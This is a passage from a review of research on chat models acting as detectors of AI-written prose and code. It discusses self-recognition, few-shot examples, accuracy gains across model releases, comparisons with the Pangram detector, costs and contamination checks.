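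| Model asked (its lab) | Anthropic texts | OpenAI texts | Google texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 95.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 98.7 | 100.0 | 94.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 68.2 | 82.7 | 32.1 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol did best on its own lab's texts, but it attributed nearly every text to OpenAI or Anthropic, so its high score on OpenAI's texts is weak evidence that it recognizes them. The other three models did slightly worse on their own lab's texts than on those of rival labs.

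Models did not recognize their own texts more easily than those of other models. Opus 5.5 named Anthropic for all the texts by its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, but for only 83.8% of its own. It named Google for 98.7% of the texts by Gemini 4 Argon, a rival released three weeks after it. It did not name the exact model for any text from the 24 models released in 2026, including its own. These models are very good at identifying a style, but they seem to identify their own writing by the same means as anyone else's.

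### The claim that a model cannot detect its own outputs

A model that cannot recognize its own text could still detect that the text is machine-written. Baidya and colleagues, however, conclude that "a model cannot reliably detect its own outputs", and they list this "generator–detector identity problem" among their central findings. They base this on a reported AUROC of 0.363 to 0.540 for Mistral-7B as a prompted detector on ELI5, where it had written the machine answers.

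The evidence is thin. Mistral-7B is missing from the paper's results tables, which cover seven prompted models, and from its summary of settings, so readers can't check the prompt, the number of texts or the corrections for answer bias. Mistral's lowest score, 0.363, exactly matches the lowest from the first Llama-2-13B run, whose results the team attributed to misconfiguration. The match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to suspect that Mistral's scores came from the same faulty software.

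A score of 0.363 is also an odd sign that a model can't detect something, because it is well below chance. As with Llama-2-13B, a reversed question or label could produce it. The model could also find its own style natural and therefore judge it human, which would support the claim, but the paper doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Even a sound low score would not be enough to show that Mistral-7B has particular trouble detecting its own text. Baidya and colleagues don't say which collection each end of its range comes from, and ChatGPT wrote the machine answers in HC3, so a failure there would have nothing to do with self-detection. Mistral-7B could also just be a weak detector, as Qwen2.5-7B was on texts it hadn't written.

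A proper test of the identity problem needs at least two models that each judge their own texts and the other's. The problem would show up if a model did worse on its own texts and the other model didn't do worse on those same texts. Baidya and colleagues could have run this test, because five of their prompted detectors also wrote 200 answers per collection for another experiment, but they report only how trained classifiers did on those answers.

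In an older study by Bhattacharjee and Liu, GPT-3.5 recognised almost none of the news articles it had written. This result is weaker support than it seems, because the model's general tendency to answer "human" explains much of the failure.

Desai and colleagues came much closer to testing whether models judge their own work differently. They collected 200 stories written after the training cut-offs of both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Opus and Sol wrote 50 each, half of them based on ideas from human stories, and people wrote the prose of the other 100. When the two models acted as detectors, both scored Sol's stories above Opus's. If judging their own work had strongly affected them, they should have disagreed about the order, and Desai and colleagues conclude that the effect was minimal.

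The overall accuracy is stronger evidence against the claim. Each detector's own stories made up a quarter of the set, so a detector that took all of them for human writing could not have scored above 75% on prose. Opus scored 98.7% and Sol 96.5%. The claim is false as a general rule, but it might hold for some weak models, since fifty stories per writer may be too few to show a small effect and nobody has rerun Mistral-7B with a documented prompt.

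## What labelled examples in the prompt change

Researchers needed labelled texts to find traces of authorship in a model's hidden states. Anyone with access to a chat model can use labelled texts more simply by pasting a few into the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. The examples affect only the reply to that prompt.

Published results conflict on whether labelled examples help. They lowered GPT-4o-mini's AUROC on HC3 from 0.847 to 0.716 in the benchmark by Baidya and colleagues, but raised GPT-4's accuracy from 52% to 85% in an experiment by n8programs.

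### What examples can add and what they can spoil

Labelled examples can clarify what the labels mean. For instance, a labelled example of a student's draft polished by ChatGPT shows whether "AI-generated" covers such text. Examples can also show how a particular generator's prose compares with that of a particular group of people, which should help most when the model has seen little machine text. Finally, they can shift the model's threshold for answering "AI", so a model that calls nearly everything human may answer "AI" more often once half the answers in its prompt are "AI".

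Learning a generator's style improves e(x), the part of the model's preference that depends on the passage, and so raises AUROC. Moving the cut-off changes only the fixed bias, b, which affects accuracy but not AUROC.

That holds only if every passage comes with the same examples. Many researchers choose new examples for each passage, so b varies between passages. Suppose a machine text has e(x) = 1 and a human text has e(x) = −1, with higher scores meaning "AI", so the detector ranks them correctly. If the machine text's examples are mostly human-written and lower its score by 1, while the human text's examples are mostly machine-written and raise its score by 2, the scores become 0 and 1. The human text now scores higher, although e(x) hasn't changed for either passage.

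A model may also copy the label of whichever example most resembles the passage. If the two are alike because both discuss mortgages, the label carries no information about who wrote the passage. Finally, examples make prompts longer and more expensive. With 16 examples, each as long as the passage, the model reads about 17 times as much text for each verdict.

### Studies in which examples hurt or did nothing

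Baidya and colleagues drew their examples from a pool of 30 labelled training texts per collection, half of them human-written. For each passage, they used TF-IDF to pick the examples that shared the most words and word pairs with it, giving more weight to rare words and pairs. The two smallest models got three examples. The larger open-weight models got five according to the paper's description, but three appear in its printed prompt. The table gives AUROC with and without the examples.

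| Model | HC3, none | HC3, examples | ELI5, none | ELI5, examples | Texts per collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 0.565 | 0.620 | 0.507 | 0.586 | 500 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.522 | 0.479 | 0.521 | 0.634 | 500 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.690 | 0.458 | 0.664 | 0.504 | 500 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.730 | 0.503 | 0.751 | 0.596 | 500 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.812 | 0.668 | 0.810 | 0.637 | 200 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.669 | 0.315 | 0.729 | 0.426 | 200 |
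| GPT-4o-mini | 0.847 | 0.716 | 0.909 | 0.782 | 200 |

The five larger models all did worse with examples on both collections, by between 0.13 and 0.35. These losses are too big to be chance, since even GPT-4o-mini's drop on HC3, one of the smallest, is nearly three times its standard error. Baidya and colleagues conclude that examples are "consistently harmful across all model scales", but this overstates their results, because the two smallest models improved in three of four comparisons. Those two were still poor detectors. TinyLlama's typical score rose from about 0.26 to about 0.69, so three examples mainly shifted it from leaning towards "human" to leaning towards "AI".

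With examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-14B's AUROC on HC3 was 0.315, roughly five standard errors below the 0.5 or so expected if the examples had merely confused it. The model was therefore ranking human texts as more machine-like than machine texts. Mislabelled examples could cause this. Baidya and colleagues had reversed the question for this model so that "yes" meant human, and examples that still used "yes" for machine would have taught it the wrong answers. Reversing the 0.315 gives 0.685, close to the 0.669 that the model scored without examples. On ELI5, reversing the score gives only 0.574, against 0.729 without examples, so mislabelling can't fully explain the results, if it happened at all.

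The number of examples is also a weakness. The software was supposed to balance the two labels for every passage, but three or five examples cannot be split evenly. One label always has a majority, and which one may depend on which texts in a small pool happen to share words with the passage, causing the varying bias described above.

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, found that examples neither helped nor hurt. They asked Qwen3-14B, a newer Alibaba model, to classify Reddit comments, half written by humans and half by three small chat models. Its AUROC was close to chance both times, at 0.498 without examples and 0.502 with 16. The comments are short, about 58 tokens for the machine-written ones, but they can still be told apart. A detector that converts a comment into a numerical summary of its writing style and compares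 that with 100 machine-written examples, more than Qwen3-14B saw, reached 0.98 on unaltered comments from the same collection.

### Studies in which examples helped

The earliest success came with GPT-3.5, which had missed most machine writing when asked without examples. *OUTFOX* (Koike, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2023) added ten labelled essays to the prompt, drawn from a collection that paired essays by American school students with machine essays on the same assignments. For each essay under test, the software found the five most similar assignments among 14,400 and included both essays for each. The best F1 on the machine class was 0.969, on a test set of 500 human and 500 machine essays, and the detector wrongly flagged only six or seven of the human ones.

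Koike and colleagues used the same word-matching method as Baidya and colleagues, but they applied it to the assignments and drew from a pool nearly 500 times as large. Each topic came with one human-written and one machine-generated essay. Because the essays in a pair share a topic and differ in the writing, a model that copies labels by topic would gain nothing from such a prompt.

In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Alshammari and Rao (2025) collected 49 human answers posted on Quora and an academic forum before ChatGPT existed, and had DeepSeek-V3 answer the same questions. They then used DeepSeek as the detector on 24 human and 25 machine answers. Without examples, it classified 40 of the 49 correctly and missed seven machine answers. With one example, it classified 36 correctly and missed 12 machine answers. With two or three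 examples it classified all 49 correctly, and with four or five it classified 48 correctly.

This proves little, mainly because the test is so small. A score of 49 out of 49 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 93%, and no false alarms on 24 human answers with a false-positive rate as high as 14%. The texts were also easy, since two commercial detectors, Copyleaks and QuillBot, scored almost perfectly on the same collection. Alshammari and Rao credit a few "carefully selected examples" but don't explain how they selected them, and examples picked because they work on the test texts will always look good. The mix of answers also varied between prompts, and the test of written reasoning had 27 machine answers and 22 human ones. The drop with a single example, at least, is to be expected, because that prompt shows only one of the two labels.

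### The n8programs experiment

The best evidence that examples help comes from n8programs, who tested this in 2026 on a public dataset from Pangram. To build the dataset, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025, *EditLens*) took human texts from before 2022 (news articles, Reddit fiction, Amazon and Google reviews, and educational web pages) and had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash write a counterpart to each. The dataset contains no peer reviews, although its name ends in "iclr", after the conference that accepted the paper.

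n8programs discloses that Pangram paid for the model access and that its chief executive, Max Spero, suggested the idea. The main finding, that ordinary chat models can do much of what Pangram sells, hardly helps the company. However, n8programs ends by recommending Pangram to anyone who needs a reliable detector, which does benefit it.

The pilot used 100 passages, half human and half machine-written. n8programs switched off reasoning and required a one-word answer to test a model's immediate impression. For each passage, new examples were drawn at random from the dataset's training texts, with equal numbers of human and machine texts. "Four-shot" means four of each, or eight in all. GPT-4 scored 52% without examples and 85% with four-shot prompts, while GPT-5.5 reached 99% with four-shot prompts. A pilot of this size has a margin of error of several points, well below GPT-4's 33-point gain.

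Pangram trained a RoBERTa encoder with 355 million parameters on the dataset's 60,000 training texts, some of them AI-edited. The encoder scored a macro-F1 of 0.997 on the human and fully machine-written test texts. GPT-5.5 came close with eight labelled examples in its prompt, but was tested on only 100 passages.

The best models already scored above 95% on the pilot, which left little room to show improvement, so n8programs built a harder set from passages that another model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, had misclassified twice. These included 3,503 machine texts but only 763 human ones, so Qwen must have mostly mistaken machine writing for human. The harder set contains all the human texts and an equal number of the machine texts, 1,526 passages in total. The table gives accuracy on them with reasoning off.

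| Model | Released | No examples | Eight of each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 72.9% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 86.8% | 96.2% |

Adding 16 labelled passages to the prompt cut Sonnet's errors from about 414 to 95 and GPT-5.5's from about 201 to 58. The gap between the models shrank from 14 points to about two. Reasoning helped much less. GPT-5.5 gained a few points from it for most example counts, while Sonnet gained 2.2 points without examples and almost nothing with them.

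n8programs still advises against using chat models as detectors, because the best of these runs, GPT-5.5 with reasoning, had a false-positive rate of 4.59%. That is 35 of the 763 human passages. A school could not accept such a rate, but it overstates the risk for ordinary writing, because every one of those passages had already fooled another model twice. The dataset's training texts include roughly 20,000 human ones. If the 763 came from those, 35 errors amount to about 0.2% of the total, before adding any that GPT-5.5 would make on the passages Qwen got right. The comparison that n8programs draws with five expert human readers, who wrongly flagged 5.6% of texts on average, is off for the same reason, since nobody had picked their texts to be difficult.

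### Why the results differ

Stronger models seem to make better use of examples, but strength can't be the only difference. Among the five larger models that Baidya and colleagues prompted, GPT-4o-mini scored highest without examples and lost the least from adding them, on both collections. The much newer Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gained from examples even on difficult texts. But GPT-3.5, which is older and probably weaker than GPT-4o-mini, did very well with the paired essays of Koike and colleagues.

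The number of examples explains even less. Sixteen did nothing for Qwen3-14B, and the same number transformed Sonnet 4.6.

How researchers chose the examples looks more important. Koike and colleagues and n8programs both gave equal numbers of examples with each label, drawn from a large pool. Baidya and colleagues gave an odd number from a pool of 30. In a collection as varied as HC3, the closest match among 30 texts will often share little with the passage beyond a few incidental words. Such a match gives a weak model something to copy but no information about style.

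Examples probably need to resemble the test texts, but resemblance isn't enough. In all of these studies, including those where examples failed, the examples came from the same sources as the test passages or very similar ones. The successes therefore share the weakness of a trained detector tested on its own collection. n8programs showed the models writing by the same three generators, in the same genres, that they then had to judge. A teacher could imitate this with essays from before 2022 and new ones from current chatbots on the same assignment, but it's unknown how much of the gain would survive if the student had used some other model. The Pangram dataset contains two sets that could test this, one of emails and one of texts by Llama-3.3-70B, but n8programs didn't use either.

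The benchmark and the n8programs experiment share no models or texts, so their results can't be compared directly. To test whether the choice of examples or the model caused the earlier loss, someone could run GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.5 on the benchmark's HC3 texts, once with its few word-matched examples and once with eight random examples of each label. If GPT-4o-mini rose above 0.847 with the balanced examples, the choice of examples caused the loss. If it fell again while GPT-5.5 improved, the cause was the model. The comparison should use AUROC, so that a better cut-off isn't mistaken for a better ability to distinguish the texts.

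### Lack of exposure or lack of ability

n8programs used the examples to test an idea about why early chat models failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 learned from text that people had mostly written before chatbots filled the web, so they may simply never have seen much machine prose. On this view, newer models do better because their training data is full of it.

The pilot scores without examples fit the idea. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 49% and GPT-4 got 52%. Models from spring and summer 2025 did better. Claude Sonnet 4 got 62%, Claude Opus 4 got 69% and GPT-4.1 got 71%, though 100 passages are too few to rank those three. By early 2026 both the GPT and the Claude series had passed 90%. Alibaba's Qwen Plus models went from 55% to 83% between two releases two months apart.

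Newer models are also more capable in general, so the timeline alone can't show that exposure was the cause. Eight labelled passages took GPT-4 from 52% to 85%, and n8programs argues that they could not have done so if the model had lacked the ability to tell the two kinds of text apart. n8programs concludes that what GPT-4 lacked was "pretraining exposure, not intelligence". This explanation also fits the results for Sonnet 4.6, which examples brought nearly level with GPT-5.5, and for GPT-3.5, which succeeded with the paired essays.

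The examples may have only corrected GPT-4's answer bias, without teaching it anything about machine style. A model that labels nearly every passage human gets about 52% accuracy, however well its underlying scores rank the passages. By the bell-curve estimate used earlier for ChatGPT, GPT-4 would have needed an AUROC of about 0.93 without examples to reach 85% through a better cut-off alone. That seems too high for a model of its age, given that the same estimate put ChatGPT at about 0.69 on other texts. So the examples probably did teach GPT-4 something about style, but the pilot's accuracies can't show how much. Repeating the test with the example labels shuffled at random would help, because any gain that remained could not come from learning which style belongs to which label.

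Exposure can't be the whole explanation, either. With examples, GPT-4 still made 15 errors where GPT-5.5 made one, and several of the open-weight models that Baidya and colleagues tested did not benefit from being shown machine text. A model apparently needs some general ability before it can learn a style from a handful of passages. Desai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between general capability and detection accuracy without examples across 61 models. But exposure and capability both grew with nearly every release, so neither that correlation nor the timeline can separate their effects. The jump between the two Qwen releases is more suggestive, because general capability is unlikely to have changed that much in two months. New training data could have caused the jump, but so could a change in which answer the model prefers.

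## How newer models caught up with trained detectors on prose

Between 2024 and late 2026, prompted detectors improved from little better than guessing on English prose to matching the best commercial classifier. Desai and colleagues give the fullest account of this rise. They tested 72 models from 13 labs, dating from July 2024 to November 2026, with the same prompt and texts. Earlier studies each covered a few models with their own prompts and texts, so a higher score in 2026 than in 2023 could have come from an easier test.

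### One prompt for every model

The texts come from 24 public datasets of peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction, academic writing, and Wikipedia and other web pages. After the team dropped documents that had unclear labels or that some model failed to classify, 36,427 remained. Ten models classified all of these, and all 72 classified a sample of 860. The documents average 751 words, so they offer far more evidence than the Reddit comments of about 58 tokens on which Qwen3-14B did no better than chance.

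Every model received the final version of the prompt that the team had developed with GPT-6.1 Sol. The prompt contains no labelled examples, and the models had no web access or other tools. They had to judge the origin of the ideas and the prose separately, so a document falls into one of four cases. A person may have supplied both, an AI may have supplied both, or an AI may have written up, rewritten or polished a person's ideas. In the fourth and rarest case, a person wrote up an AI's ideas in their own words.

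One of these rare documents is a story about a lantern and a firefly. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, estimated that AI contributed 90% of the ideas and 10% of the prose, and both verdicts were right. It attributed the ideas mostly to AI because the story makes stock choices and states its moral, and the prose mostly to a human because it contains slips that a model would be unlikely to make, such as "mistook greatness with size".

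The main accuracy score is the average of the accuracies on the four cases, weighted equally regardless of how many documents each contains. Only 50 documents have human prose and AI ideas, and all 50 are in the sample of 860, so classifying one of them correctly rather than incorrectly raises a model's score by half a percentage point.

### From 55% to 94%

| Model | Released | Weights | Prose accuracy, average of four cases |
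|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | closed | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | closed | 75% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | open | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | closed | 94% |

A detector that gives every text the same label scores 50% on this average, so GPT-4o's 55% is hardly better.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, performed best among the open-weight models. In the breakdown by case, the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 has no score for AI prose with human ideas because it defines AI-edited text differently than the datasets do.

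| Detector | Human prose, human ideas (229) | Human prose, AI ideas (50) | AI prose, AI ideas (287) | AI prose, human ideas (294) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6% | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 98.7% | 76.0% | 95.1% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.6% | 70.0% | 89.5% | 51.4% |
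| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.6% | 56.0% | 89.5% | 53.4% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 100.0% | 96.0% | 96.5% | – |

Kimi averages about 97% and Fable about 98% on documents that are wholly human or wholly AI. More than nine-tenths of the 11-point overall gap between them comes from the two mixed cases. Kimi mislabeled 12 of the 50 human-written stories with AI ideas as AI prose, and it missed more of the human texts that a model had reworked than Fable did. Someone who only wants to know whether a chatbot wrote a whole essay would lose little accuracy by using Kimi, the best open model. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open model, wrongly flagged 33 of the 229 fully human documents.

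Desai and colleagues also report a stricter score, which counts a document only if a model gets both the ideas and the prose right. A model that always gives the same pair of answers scores 25%. GPT-4o scored 27%, GPT-5.2 59% and Fable 91%. Kimi scored 63%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.7 (62%), which Anthropic released in April 2026, so the best open model was roughly six months behind the closed ones.

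### Level with Pangram

Trained detectors range from very good to very bad, so the meaning of a claim that a chat model has matched one depends on which detector it was. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram, two other commercial detectors and a RoBERTa classifier trained on text from GPT-2. It used 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages from each of four chat models. Pangram's AUROC never fell below 0.997 for any genre or generator, while RoBERTa's ranged from 0.40 to 0.78. Pangram was also the only one of the four detectors to keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy elsewhere. Jabarian and Imas declare no financial or personal interest in the results.

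Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran another test in 2026 with 495 human passages, all from before ChatGPT. The Decoder, a news site, reported that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them and Originality.ai flagged 19. None of the three missed more than 0.7% of ordinary machine text, though they missed much more when a model imitated a particular author from samples. Pangram is therefore a hard detector to match. Desai and colleagues included texts from both studies in their corpus.

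The next table compares Pangram with some of the ten models that judged the full corpus. ProseLens is an open trained detector from an overlapping group of researchers. The human documents are the 9,687 English ones whose authorship the team trusted.

| Detector | Fully AI documents caught (of 16,149) | Human documents flagged (of 9,687) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 10 |
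| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 1 |
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 95.4% | 9 |
| ProseLens | 93.9% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 208 |

Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram are practically tied. Each caught about 97% of the AI documents, and they differ by one false accusation, which could easily be chance. Opus and Sol balanced missed AI documents against false accusations slightly differently. Sol missed about 180 AI documents and Pangram about 530, but Sol falsely flagged ten people and Pangram none. If both were equally likely to accuse a human writer, the chance that Sol would make all ten errors is about one in a thousand, so Pangram is probably a little safer for human writers. A stricter cut-off for Sol might remove this difference, but Sol would then miss some of the extra AI documents it caught.

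These false-positive rates apply only to English. To reach 9,687 documents, the team excluded 2,002 others labeled as human-written, including all the non-English ones, which it suspected of involving machine translation, and some web pages with faults such as an AI-written summary at the end. Based on the results for all 11,689 human documents, Opus flagged roughly 70 of the excluded ones (3.5%), Sol roughly 105 (5%), and Pangram about a dozen. Some of these flags may be right, if software did translate the text. But the models may also be worse at judging other languages, so a school that teaches in Spanish or Korean shouldn't count on a rate of one false accusation in a thousand.

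The researchers have ties to the companies whose products they tested. Bradley Emi works at Pangram Labs, which gave the team free credits. Another researcher works at Google DeepMind, and a Google programme also supported the research. As in the experiment by n8programs, the main result does not favour Pangram. The tie to Pangram matters more in one of the team's checks on newer texts, which treats Pangram's verdicts as correct.

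### The price of a verdict

Pangram's standard price is $0.05 per 100 words, or $376 for 1,000 documents of average length. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $27 for that many documents at OpenAI's standard prices, about a fourteenth as much, and the team paid $12.52 by submitting them in bulk. Opus 5.5 cost about $55, Gemini 4 Carbon about $93 and Fable 5.2 about $195. Fable was the most accurate model in the sample, but the team left it out because running it on the whole corpus would have cost about $7,000.

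In 2025, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram was the cheapest of the three commercial detectors they tested. Per correctly flagged passage, it cost half as much as Originality.ai and about a third as much as GPTZero. Chat models are now cheaper than all three, at least at those relative prices, but not cheaper than a trained detector with open weights, such as ProseLens, which anyone can run on their own hardware.

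Users of low-priced models have less control over when the model changes. DeepSeek released a new build of V4.1 Flash in October 2026, five weeks after the previous one, and prose accuracy on the 860 documents fell from 80.7% to 74.2%. A school that had tested the September build and chosen a cut-off for it would have had to repeat both steps.

### Whether the models had seen the texts before

Most of the 24 datasets are public, and some were online before the newest models finished training. A model could have memorised a passage, or read a web page that lists which passages are machine-written. High accuracy on such texts might then be a poor predictor of the model's accuracy on an essay it had never seen.

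Desai and colleagues checked whether memorised texts explained the score, using the 200 stories from their test of whether models judge their own writing differently. All the stories were newer than the detectors' training cut-offs. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the fiction in the main corpus, so memorisation can't account for much of the score, at least in fiction.

For news, the team used 1,000 articles published after every model in the comparison had been released. Nobody knows for certain who wrote these articles, so the team measured how often the chat models agreed with Pangram, which was 93% to 98% of the time. Of the 812 articles that Pangram labelled human, the chat models flagged between 0.5% and 5% as AI, whereas the strongest models flagged 0.01% to 0.1% of the older English texts.

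This could mean that false accusations are more common on new writing, or that the chat models caught machine-written articles that Pangram missed. A rough calculation supports the second reading for the best model. If most of the 188 articles that Pangram didn't label human came from a model, and Pangram missed 3.3% of machine articles, as it did in the main corpus, then about six of the 812 articles it labeled human were machine-written. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged only four, so all four could be correct. A model that flagged 5%, or about 40 articles, must have been wrong about most of them, unless Pangram is much weaker on new articles than on old ones.

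Dates are another possible shortcut. Many of the human texts are from before ChatGPT, so a model could answer "human" whenever a passage mentions a year such as 2014. Opus 5.5 used this argument in 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts. When an AI had written up a person's ideas, Opus judged the prose correctly 80.3% of the time, but only 35.4% of the time when it cited a date.

To test whether dates drove the verdicts, the team replaced every year with "2026" in 190 documents that mentioned one. Opus, Sol and Carbon each changed at most four verdicts on prose and at most four on ideas, no more than when the team ran the same prompt twice. So Opus probably reached its verdict on other grounds and then cited the date in support. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, however, changed 29 of its verdicts on ideas from "human" to "AI". Other clues to a text's age may still have affected the verdicts,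 because an article with altered years may still name an old president or a discontinued phone.

The simplest way to avoid contamination is to use unpublished texts. Fein did this with private writing samples in "Has the Bitter Lesson Come for AI Detectors?", which appeared on 30 September 2026, according to *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, the home page of the model-testing company Vals AI. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on specialist knowledge. Desai and colleagues, who set out to extend Fein's result two months later, report that Fein found Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra competitive with commercial detectors on prose. Because Fein reached the same conclusion separately and with unpublished texts, it is unlikely that either leaked datasets or one team's choice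 of prompt explains it.

### Why newer models do better

Researchers have offered three explanations for the rise in detection accuracy: newer models have read more machine text, they are more capable in general, and they reason for longer before they answer. All three changed at once, so each would correlate with accuracy across releases even if it had no effect.

Newer models may detect AI text better because they have seen more of it. Russell, Glickenhaus and colleagues (2026), cited by Desai and colleagues, estimated that AI had produced 31.1% of the text on good-quality web pages from August 2026. GPT-4o was trained on earlier web text, much less of which was AI-generated. GPT-4's large gain from labelled examples in the n8programs experiment also suggests that exposure helps.

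Exposure to a source's writing matters for the related task of identifying that source. When Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 who wrote a Reddit comment, it was right for 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in that forum over the past year, and for 2% of comments by users with none. Fable also named the exact model behind 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but did so for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

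Telling machine text from human text doesn't seem to require that sort of familiarity. Opus 5.5 recognised nearly all of Sol's stories as AI, although OpenAI released Sol a week after Opus. If exposure to AI text helps, models must be learning features that many generators share. The web now contains a lot of AI writing, and models might also learn these features from the many articles that describe them.

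The case for general capability rests on a correlation of 0.94, across 61 models, between the stricter score (both ideas and prose right) and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale. The square of the correlation is 0.88, so differences in the index could account statistically for 88% of the variance in accuracy. Part of the link may come from the test itself, because the prompt is long, it asks two questions that are easy to confuse, and the team counted unreadable replies as wrong. A weak model can lose points for misunderstanding the task as well as for misjudging the text.

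Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks privately before it replies, is harder to assess. Desai and colleagues varied it in tests that asked models to identify Reddit users. Fable's accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest for users it had learned a little about, but stayed at about 90% for users it had learned a lot about. More thinking seems to help a model recall what it has only partly learned. When the task was to tell human writing from AI writing, n8programs found that reasoning added only a few points.

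Among the 72 models, a few comparisons hold some of these factors roughly constant. The table uses the stricter score, which is 25% for a model that gives the same answers every time.

| Models compared | What stays roughly the same | What changes | Ideas and prose both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol | Lab, release day, effort setting | Price, and presumably size | 53%, 60%, 67% |
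| DeepSeek V3 and R1-0528 | The underlying pretrained model | Later training, including training to reason | 28%, 38% |
| Qwen3 32B and Qwen3.8 27B | Lab and size | Fifteen months of development | 31%, 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash | Lab and product line | Nine months of development | 54%, 54%, 52% |

The three GPT-5.6 models came out on the same day in July 2026, so their training data is probably of similar age. The most expensive still beat the cheapest by 14 points, which favours capability as the explanation. The comparison doesn't isolate capability, though, because larger models also retain more of their training data and so may learn more from the same exposure.

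The two DeepSeek models share their pretraining, so new web text can't explain why the one trained to reason did ten points better. But R1-0528 still did far worse than later models, so reasoning alone gives only a limited improvement. The Flash models are the strongest evidence that release date alone doesn't explain the gains, because they made no progress between December 2025 and September 2026 while the best models improved greatly. This comparison is still imperfect, since Google may have trained all three Flash models on similar data, and the first ran at a higher effort setting than the other two.

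Capability seems to explain more of the recent gains than exposure to machine text and writing about it. The main evidence is that models released around the same time differ so much in how well they detect machine prose. Exposure may still have been necessary. A very capable model without it might do no better than GPT-4 did, but no such model exists to test.

Better experiments could separate the effects of reasoning, capability and exposure to machine-written text. The cheapest would run one model on the 860 documents at every effort setting, which would measure the effect of reasoning directly and cost about $11 per run with Sol at bulk prices. To separate exposure from capability, researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same web data, but with the machine-written pages in one copy's data replaced by human ones. If only the copy that had read machine text could detect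 it, exposure would be the cause. A third copy, trained on human articles about AI writing but no machine text, would show whether models learn from the prose or from descriptions of it. A simpler statistical check would predict each model's accuracy from its capability score and training cut-off together. Cheap new models and expensive old ones would be the informative cases, because they combine a late cut-off with lower capability or an early cut-off with higher capability.

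Whether exposure to recent text or general capability matters more would affect what users of cheaper detectors can expect. If exposure matters most, small models should improve whenever their makers retrain them on recent text. If capability matters most, they will improve only as fast as they do at other tasks. Qwen3.8 27B, which is small enough for a university to run on its own machines, already labels 99.6% of fully human documents correctly and catches 89.5% of fully AI ones.

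## Detecting machine-written code

The strongest chat models caught up with trained detectors on English prose. Program code contains fewer clues for every kind of detector, and most studies of prompted detectors on code test older models.

### Why programs carry less evidence

A Python programmer who wants to repeat a step ten times will nearly always write "for i in range(10):". The language's grammar requires the brackets and the colon. Many programmers also run a formatter, such as gofmt for Go or Black for Python, which rewrites spacing and line breaks to one standard and erases the author's own formatting habits.

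Short programs leave even fewer choices. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) had several chat models solve 257 short Python exercises. The researchers then removed the comments, type hints (labels for the kind of data a function takes) and docstrings (descriptions at the top of a function), replaced local names with v_0, v_1 and so on, and standardised the layout. After these changes, 26% to 33% of the paired solutions were identical for three of the model pairs they compared.

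Forced tokens also weaken likelihood-based detection. Suppose that 60% of the words in an essay are real choices, with an average log-probability of −1 if a machine wrote them and −2 if a person did, and that the other words are nearly certain, at −0.05 either way. The machine essay averages −0.62 and the human one −1.22, a gap of 0.60. In a program where only 20% of the tokens are real choices, the averages are −0.24 and −0.44, and the gap shrinks to 0.20. The share of real choices also varies between programs for reasons unrelated to authorship. A human program with only 10% averages −0.245, almost exactly the machine program's score. (These numbers are invented, but Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, gives the same reason for why code is harder than prose.)

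The results fit this account. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning*, collected human functions from GitHub and had ChatGPT write a counterpart to each from its description. The resulting dataset, HMCorp, has about 289,000 pairs in Python and 222,000 in Java. DetectGPT, which reached an AUROC of 0.95 on news articles, scored 0.546 on the Python functions and 0.471 on the Java ones. Using a model trained on code to reword the passages raised the Python score only to 0.560. DetectGPT was at a disadvantage because its probabilities came from GPT-2, which had not written the code. But GPT-2 had not written the ChatGPT answers in HC3 either, and perplexity still reached 0.91 there.

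### The traces that remain

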